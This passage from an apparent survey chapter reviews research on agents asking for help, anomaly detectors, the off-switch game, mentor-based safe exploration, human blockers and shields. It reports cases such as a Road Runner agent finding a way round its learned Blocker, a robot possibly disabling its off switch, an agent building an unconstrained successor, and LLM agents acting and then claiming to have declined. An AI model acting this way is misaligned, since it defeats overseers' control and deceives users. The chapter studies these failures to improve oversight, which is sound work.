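| No detector | – | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each setting is best for one of the three accident severities. When an accident is only as bad as 100 checks, the two more sensitive settings are worse than having no detector. The designer therefore has to know roughly how bad an accident is before setting the threshold, and the detector's score does not contain that information.

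### Whether an alarm comes in time

Most studies of detectors measure how well they separate normal steps from abnormal ones. In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues asked whether the alarm would have prevented an accident. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes and had no accidents. They then changed the box in five ways and counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 cm.

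For each accident, they replayed the episode from the same start and froze the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. This showed the last moment at which stopping would have helped, which was on average 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. They set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of normal steps would trigger it. These are the results for the dynamics-model detector:

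| Change to the box | Accidents in 100 episodes | AUROC | Accidents with an alarm in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the size | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 times the weight | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Starts near the table's edge | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moves by itself | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

A high AUROC can be misleading. In the moving-box case, the detector separated normal from abnormal steps almost perfectly, but it gave a timely warning for fewer than a third of the 68 accidents. Freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of those 68. Across all five changes, freezing early enough would have prevented 151 of 198 accidents but not the other 47, so a better fallback than stopping might matter as much as a better detector.

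Averaged over the five changes, the dynamics model gave a timely alarm for 65% of accidents and had a false alarm rate of 81%. For a distance detector, the figures were 52% and 85%, although both detectors had an average AUROC of 0.90. The distance detector was better than the dynamics model when the box started near the edge, with timely alarms for 92% of accidents, but much worse with the heavy box, at 10%. A designer therefore can't tell which detector to pick without knowing what will change.

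Part of the false alarm problem comes from measuring the rate per step rather than per run. If 1% of normal steps trigger an alarm and the errors are independent, a run of 50 normal steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

### YRC-Bench: handing over control and taking it back

An agent deciding whether to ask for help has to detect new or dangerous situations, but it also has to weigh the drawbacks of asking and judge when it can manage alone again. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this whole decision, called YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". In it, a novice agent that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert chooses the next action. The policy can use the current observation and the novice's internal signals,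 but it has no access to the expert's reasoning and cannot practise with the expert beforehand.

The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games from Procgen and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the mazes and games, the unfamiliar tasks are mostly larger or harder versions of the familiar ones, and on the robot arm they involve new shapes and colours. The experts are programs that already do the unfamiliar tasks well.

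The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes, equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 20 steps and α is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.2 points per step. If the expert does the whole task, the score is 10 − 4 = 6. If the novice would earn 4 points alone but 10 with the expert's help on five crucial steps, the score with that help is 10 − 1 = 9. The final score combines the results for several values of α between 0 and 1.

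A designer cannot see the unfamiliar tasks when choosing the threshold at which the novice asks the expert for help. Danesh and colleagues solved this by simulating the situation on the training tasks, with a less trained copy of the novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. This requires knowing roughly how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they could not make the simulation realistic enough.

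They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies:

- three fixed rules: always use the expert, never use the expert, or toss a fair coin at every step
- a biased coin, with the probability of asking chosen in the rehearsal
- five confidence scores calculated from the novice's output
- seven versions of a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to place training data close to one central point and measures the distance from it
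- seven coordination policies that learned by reinforcement

The last group trained with the real expert on the unfamiliar tasks, which breaks the rules of the benchmark. Danesh and colleagues used these policies to estimate the best possible performance. The seven versions in each of the last two groups differ in their input, which is the raw observation, the novice's internal features, its action probabilities or some combination of these.

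No method that followed the rules was reliably best, and even the most successful ones came first in only three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in the rehearsal came first in 14 environments, and the fixed rules in the other five. The biased coin beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which may be because an occasional expert move is enough to free a stuck novice, whenever it comes.

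The confidence scores clearly beat Deep SVDD, a more elaborate novelty-detection method, in 10 environments. The best ordinary methods came close to the estimated optimum in a door-and-key maze, a maze with lava and a climbing game, but fell well short on the robot arm. In the arm's box-packing task, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, while the weakest of the seven reinforcement-learned policies scored 0.83. In the other four arm tasks, the weakest of these policies beat the best ordinary method by 21% to 40%.

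To find the cause of the gap, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the method at a time. Choosing the threshold with perfect knowledge of the unfamiliar tasks helped noticeably in only two games. Allowing the richer policies learned by reinforcement as candidates helped substantially in 10 environments. Comparing a single score with a threshold therefore seems too crude for many tasks, even when the threshold is chosen carefully.

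The reinforcement-learned policies also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observation instead of only the novice's internal signals. This suggests that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop a clear internal record of its own limits.

The experts in the benchmark never tire or misunderstand, and using their help lowers the score by the same amount at every moment. The score is an average return, so a fall into lava counts only for the points lost. The results are good evidence about efficient cooperation but weaker evidence about preventing catastrophes.

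### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

A language model can say that it is unsure, so it might seem better able than a robot to ask for help. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction, conflicting records or a broken tool. To pass a pair, the agent has to act in the first task and refuse or ask a question in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

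Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. In the GPT-5 family, later models got better at acting but worse at holding back. The exact scores are dated, because the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Seven of them cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined.

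Better detection alone would not fix most of these failures. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already received it from a tool and carried on.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between noticing a problem and acting on it. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding contradictions. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, the best model solved only about one in ten.

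GPT-5.3-Codex found 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61%, but only 11% when it had just the task description and could not explore the database. A single check for missing information before the work starts would therefore miss most of the gaps. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also penalize irrelevant questions. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps found and the share of questions that were relevant. If an agent asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps, it finds 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, so it scores 14.5%.

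They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for a relevant question, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and got a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Under the per-question rewards alone, asking a question raises the expected reward when it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging evidence that the skill is general, although the test sets were small and the designers had planted every gap.

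In real work nobody has a list of the gaps, so the agent has to estimate its own chance of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a model that updates this estimate as it works and hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. If the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time and using it carries a penalty of 20% of the value of a success, the weaker model should hand over the task when its own chance is below 70%. If its true chance is 60% but it estimates 85%, it will wrongly keep the task. The method failed in this way in simulations when the estimates were poor, and the paper leaves open whether the probabilities that current language models assign to each word are accurate enough for the method to work.

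## What an agent can guarantee by asking for help

Even an agent that estimates its own chances well can face a choice about which it knows nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest case "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes them.

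Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability *p*. If the first action leads to Heaven, the agent ends up in Hell with probability 1 − *p*. If the second action does, the agent ends up in Hell with probability *p*. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no algorithm can guarantee more than a 50% chance of reaching Heaven in both worlds.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 point per step as long as it repeats one action, but the other action traps it in a state where it earns nothing. In the second, the two actions swap roles. Every algorithm loses a fixed share of the available reward in at least one of the two environments, however long it runs.

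Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake can be repaired, for example by resetting the agent after each episode. Some judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly because all actions there are equally good. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help. In Heaven or Hell, asking a mentor who knows the way once is enough.

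### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Exploring more carefully does not remove the danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. The definition sets no limit on how long this takes.

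Suppose such an agent presses a red button ten times without benefit and then never presses it again. Some possible world behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but in it an eleventh press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it gives up in both and misses that reward in the second. To be asymptotically optimal, it must therefore keep trying every finite sequence of actions in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

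Some of those sequences may be fatal. An agent that keeps taking the same small risk, like the delivery robot that always goes through the crowd, will almost surely not survive. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent with no way to destroy itself, such as an autopilot that cannot crash its plane, is probably no longer in control.

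The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. According to the paper, the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a great height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Anyone who never tests such a possibility has given up on asymptotic optimality.

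An agent that weighs what it could gain from an experiment against what it could lose may also stop exploring. In one example, a safe action gives half a point per step. Another action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 point per step from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a point rises to 99%, and another attempt is no longer worth losing half a point. This is sensible, but it protects the agent only if its initial beliefs make the fatal experiment seem not worth trying.

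### When it pays to let someone else decide

Asking helps only if the answer is better than the agent's own guess. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision by a robot that wants to benefit a person but is unsure what an action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

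Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A person who knows the true value will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is harmful, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

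$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.1 \times 50 \times e \;=\; 9 - 14e$$

Waiting is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 36%. If asking takes a point's worth of the person's time, the limit falls to 29%. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the value of waiting falls to 2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

The two kinds of error do different amounts of damage. A person who approves everything without looking leaves the robot with 4 points, the same as if it had acted alone. A person who stops everything leaves it with 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the person wrongly stops 27% of the good actions but allows fewer than 1% of the harmful ones, and waiting is still worth about 6.5 points.

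The more certain the robot is, the better the person's judgement has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, acting at once is worth 9.4 and a perfect veto is worth 9.9, so waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot with no doubt should wait only for a person who is never wrong. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. As the paper points out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

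The conclusion is dangerous when the robot is overconfident. Suppose it believes the chance of harm is 1% when the true figure is 10%, and the person errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that waiting is worth 7.8 and acting 9.4, so it acts. At the true 10% risk, waiting is worth 6.2 and acting 4.

Making the robot doubt everything would not solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from. The game also treats the person's decision as the only source of information. A robot that could learn the action's value in another way might do better to disable the switch, learn the value, and then decide for itself.

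### Asking less and less often

A robot that makes a million decisions cannot wait for approval every time. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees its current state at each step and decides whether to ask a mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that state, and then the agent acts. Nobody resets the agent, and it learns only from the mentor's answers.

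Regret is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point minus the agent's. The mentor's run is separate from the agent's, so if the agent is in Hell and the mentor would have gone to Heaven, regret grows at every step. The goal is for both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

Being able to ask for help does not guarantee that an agent will avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an agent either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid every catastrophe. Guaranteeing that an agent can avoid both outcomes requires two further assumptions.

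The first is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's advice for one state is almost as good in a similar state. If μ(*s*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after taking action *a* in state *s*, and π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy, then for any two states

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The right-hand side is a constant *L* times the distance between the states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If *L* is 0.1 per millimetre, using the advice for the first spot on the second adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

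The second assumption is that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One such set contains every policy of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than d", because each answer from the mentor narrows down d. The standard proof for sets like this also requires some randomness in the states that come up, so that obstacles cannot keep appearing at exactly the distances where the agent is still unsure.

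The agent combines the two assumptions as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent finds the most similar stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that state is above a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the answer and stores it. Otherwise it follows the prediction.
4. It also asks at random moments, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

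A wrong prediction that passes the distance test adds at most *L* × ε to the chance of a catastrophe, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state. Multiplying this by the number of wrong predictions gives an upper bound on the total added risk. If a single number describes the state and the agent takes a million steps, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the recommended threshold ε is 0.001 and the agent makes about 32 wrong predictions, which together add at most about 3.2% to the chance of a catastrophe.

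This limits the total risk and not just the average risk per step, which matters because small risks add up over a million steps.

A catastrophe at the start could lose the reward of all million steps, so a 3.2% chance of one corresponds to a regret of about 31,600 steps' reward. For a state that *n* numbers describe and a run of *T* steps, the limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow in proportion to

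$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is always below 1, so both shares eventually approach zero, but the speed depends heavily on *n*:

| Numbers that describe the state | Exponent | Limit at a million steps | Share of all steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |

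At one step per second, 10²² steps would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. The agent must have asked about a state close to each one it might meet, and the number of states this requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *n*. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line at intervals of a tenth of its length, but the same spacing in ten dimensions takes ten billion points. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, each of which adds a dimension.

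These are worst-case limits, and a robot that visits only a small part of its possible states may need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues also expect that recordings of the mentor made before the robot starts would help considerably.

Kosoy achieves much better rates with stronger assumptions. These are that there are finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take the same action. It can eventually do almost as well as the best possible policy, even if the advisor seldom does.

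With a discount factor of 0.999999, which corresponds to planning about a million steps ahead, Kosoy's formulas give a regret limit of about 3.2% and roughly 32 questions if we ignore the constants. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, they multiply both figures by at least 1,000, and the regret limit then exceeds the total possible reward.

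### Pessimism about anything new

Other agents decide when to ask for help by considering how badly an unfamiliar action could turn out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to β, for example 95%, and judges every plan by whichever of these models makes that plan do worst.

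Such an agent would hardly ever explore, so it asks a mentor for help. It asks whenever the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

The safety proof relies on the fact that, for any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, this model predicts as well as the true one, so experience cannot make it less plausible relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this model among those it considers, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then does something else or asks for help.

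The probability that the agent itself is the first to cause the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is how plausible the doomed model is compared with it. If these are 0.1 and 0.001, the designer has to set β to 99.9999% to keep the probability below 1%.

The pessimistic agent can avoid a catastrophe without anyone having to describe or even recognise it. This is an advantage over supervision in which a person watches for danger and intervenes. A pilot may never perform a dangerous, complicated sequence of switch settings because it would not occur to them, but they may also not recognise the danger if someone else begins it. The agent avoids the sequence because the pilot has never performed it.

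Cohen and colleagues take a related approach with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and earlier agents that explored on their own.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution more simply, by changing the rewards that the agent considers possible. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs also allow for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. Once the agent has received good rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose, like an employee whose generous pay discourages them from leaving.

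The agent normally chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Before each action it checks the value it expects from its best policy, scaled so that 1 point at every step gives a value of 1. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. If *q* is the probability that the reward will be −*L* from now on, the value is at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,q$$

so the agent always hands over once *q* reaches 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 99 this is a 2% chance of disaster.

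The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, for long stretches, to learn from what the mentors do. In the proof's schedule, the chance of starting such a stretch at step *t* is *t* to the power of −1/3, and the stretches gradually get longer. The share of time under a mentor slowly approaches zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still about 70% around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

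Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem states that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in *T* steps grows only slightly faster than *T* to the power of 2/3, a power that equals 10,000 when *T* is a million. But the detailed bound contains a term with *L*², and for *L* = 99 that term alone makes the bound meaningless until about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. The theorem also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over in the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still satisfy it. Avoiding ruin therefore depends on the safety theorem.

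The safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognise from the agent's history. If the shortest such program has *K* bits and *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *C* is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. A short program makes the event's first occurrence easy to distinguish from everything before it, so the agent gives noticeable weight to worlds in which disaster starts at exactly that moment.

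A larger *L* covers more complicated events but leads to more handovers. The next table ignores *C* and assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and an environment that a program of only 100 bits could describe:

| *L* | Chance of disaster that forces a handover | Longest event description covered | Limit on safety handovers over the agent's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 3 bits | 62,000 |
| 99 | 2% | 6 bits | 686,000 |
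| 999 | 0.2% | 9 bits | 6.9 million |

Nine bits are about one character of text. To cover an event whose description takes 100 bits, *L* would have to be about 10³⁰. A designer could choose a programming language in which important disasters have short descriptions, but only for disasters they have thought of.

The agent cannot tell whether a new event is good or bad. If success at a task requires something no mentor could achieve, the agent may never attempt it. If *L* is large enough, even the agent's history reaching exactly a million bits can cause a handover, because that moment has a short description.

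Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. By the time a mentor takes over the original agent, it may be too late to stop the successor.

### A mentor who never slips

In all these results, the agent's safety depends on how safely the mentor acts. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against whatever the mentor does. If the mentor always sends the delivery robot through the crowd, the robot can meet the guarantee and still almost certainly be destroyed.

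A mentor's rare mistakes weaken guarantees that an agent will avoid what the mentor would never do. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably takes only actions that the mentor has some chance of taking. If the mentor is a tired driver with a one-in-a-million chance of turning into oncoming traffic, this guarantee allows the agent to make that turn. Kosoy's agent has the same weakness, because it treats any action that the advisor might take as safe.

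A mentor who is safe when acting alone may also be less safe after taking over from the agent. A good driver avoids icy mountain roads, so their record is little evidence of how they would handle a car that is already skidding on one. Ebtekar and Cohen require that the mentors avoid the catastrophe even from situations that other policies have created, but leave open how realistic this is.

The models also assume that the mentor is always available and answers before anything else happens. Even in the easiest case in the first table, answering 31,600 questions at one minute each would take 66 eight-hour days. Real people also make mistakes and need time to understand a situation.

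### A measure of similarity

The agent in the 2025 paper has to measure the distance to the nearest stored state perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, but the detectors researchers have tested are far from perfect.

A suitable distance measure may not exist if the agent's observations leave something out. For the car that cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car, the distance between the two is zero but the right actions differ, so no value of *L* can make the formula for local generalisation true. The car would not ask for help when it met an ambulance, and would instead reuse the mentor's advice to keep driving.

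A measure that puts more distance between dangerous and harmless states can fix this only if the car has the missing information. Such a measure also makes the agent ask more questions. If all distances double and the threshold stays the same, the agent needs about twice as many stored states in one dimension and about 1,000 times as many in ten.

The pessimistic agents do not need a measure of distance, because their initial beliefs determine what counts as new. Those beliefs have to include the true environment and, for each unprecedented event, a world in which it leads to disaster. An agent that gives such a world a probability of zero has no reason to avoid the event.

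### Whether a computer could run the agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent considers every environment that any program could describe, and no computer can carry out that calculation. Cohen and Hutter's agent can limit itself to models that run within a set time, but it is practical only with very few models. The algorithm from the 2025 paper is computable. Its main difficulty is building a list of policies that represents the whole set, which takes a great deal of computation unless the set is simple.

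Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their agent, since some evidence suggests that large networks favour simple explanations in a similar way. They have not tested this. The proofs would not automatically apply to such an approximation, because they depend on the exact probabilities that the ideal agent assigns to disasters it has never seen. A network learns its probabilities from data, and no data exist to correct them for a disaster that has never happened.

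## Human intervention in practice and its limits

The mentors in those proofs are always available and answer at once. Developers who give the job to real people use four main arrangements:

- Approval before an action. The system proposes an action and waits until a person allows it, as many coding agents do before they run a command.
- Supervision with takeover. The system acts without waiting, and a person watches and takes control if something looks wrong.
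- Remote assistance on request. The system works alone and contacts a person elsewhere when it cannot continue.
- Automatic blocking. A program checks each action and stops the dangerous ones. It either learns what to block from people's decisions or applies rules that people wrote in advance.

The limits of human intervention depend on the person's role. If the system waits for approval, a slow response only delays the work. If a person supervises instead, the system acts unless they intervene in time. Remote assistants see only the problems that the system reports, so they are not alerted when a car mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary vehicle.

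### Four hours of watching Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn by trial and error without a single catastrophe. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down video game and saw the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. Two of the researchers did this for about four and a half hours.

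They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It blocked any action whose danger score exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and they never switched it off.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the team picked one event per game:

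| Game | Event to avoid | Without oversight | With the person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 events | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 events | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 events, or 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents still learned to play well. But the team had chosen events that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

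For comparison, other agents received the penalty but nobody blocked their actions. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them, even in Pong, where the penalty exceeded anything an agent could earn in an episode. The cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new data. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer encounters the penalty for going there. When Saunders and colleagues switched learning off, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions at random. So even if a penalty is large enough to make the safe policy the best one, a network may not keep following that policy.

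### Why the Blocker failed in Road Runner

Agents that play Road Runner often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat Level 1, where they score more than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

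That corner looks unlike the rest of the level, which presumably misled the Blocker. A classifier like this learns from the situations a beginner gets into, so it faces its own distribution shift when the agent improves and reaches different ones. Here the agent also earned points from every death the Blocker failed to prevent, so its training amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, much like the attacks on KataGo.

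Some of those mistakes came from errors in the person's labels. The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. In Pong, where the danger was simple, the Blocker worked on every agent they tried, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why other games would take years

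Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time *C* as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames watched for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours.

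Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If the team had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A better-behaved agent takes longer to oversee, because the person has to watch more safe behaviour to see each mistake.

Some dangers also appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take a year or more of human time. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of round-the-clock work. They concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

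More efficient learning algorithms or starting the agent in dangerous places would shorten these times. In Space Invaders, the agent stayed near the left barrier after the person had blocked it there, and labelling shots at the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The team avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar region, but that requires a detector that misses no new danger.

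### Shields

A shield bases its decisions on a mathematical model rather than on examples. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. The designer lists the unsafe states and describes what each action can lead to. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states, marking as dangerous every state from which the environment could force the agent into one of them in the next step, whatever the agent does. It repeats this with the newly marked states until it finds no more. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent out of every unsafe or marked state.

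On the lava grid, a shield whose model includes the slippery floor blocks the shortcut and leaves the longer routes open. A shield also catches mistakes made well before an accident, such as driving too fast to stop.

Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated delivery drone, treating a second drone as an opponent trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed, even during training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed.

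Wind or faulty sensors can make complete safety impossible. The shield then allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. In a windy test, drones with a limit of 3% or 5% learned faster and collected more reward than drones with no shield or with a limit of zero.

A limit of this kind can permit a total risk far above the stated figure. Suppose an agent has four chances to take an action with a 10% risk, and the limit is 10%. The shield allows the action every time, because the agent could still be careful from then on. If the agent takes it all four times, the chance of disaster is 34%. Likewise, under a 5% limit, the delivery robot could go through the crowd on every trip.

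*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a budget for the remaining risk. Each trip through the crowd would use part of it, and once too little remained, the robot would have to take the safe route.

### What a shield has to know

A shield needs a list of unsafe states, a model of how actions lead to them, and reliable information about the current state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that designers seldom know how actions change the state. Their method uses recorded data to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, and assumes the worst value in that range. The safety guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns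 its model while the agent runs. In most test environments, it allowed about as many violations as a shield with the true model.

Neither method can identify a kind of danger that the designer left out of the list of states, such as hostile people in a crowd. A shield also cannot ensure that a camera system recognises an ambulance. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when the real environment breaks the model's assumptions, a shield can also be too restrictive, blocking useful actions or preventing the agent from ever finishing its task.

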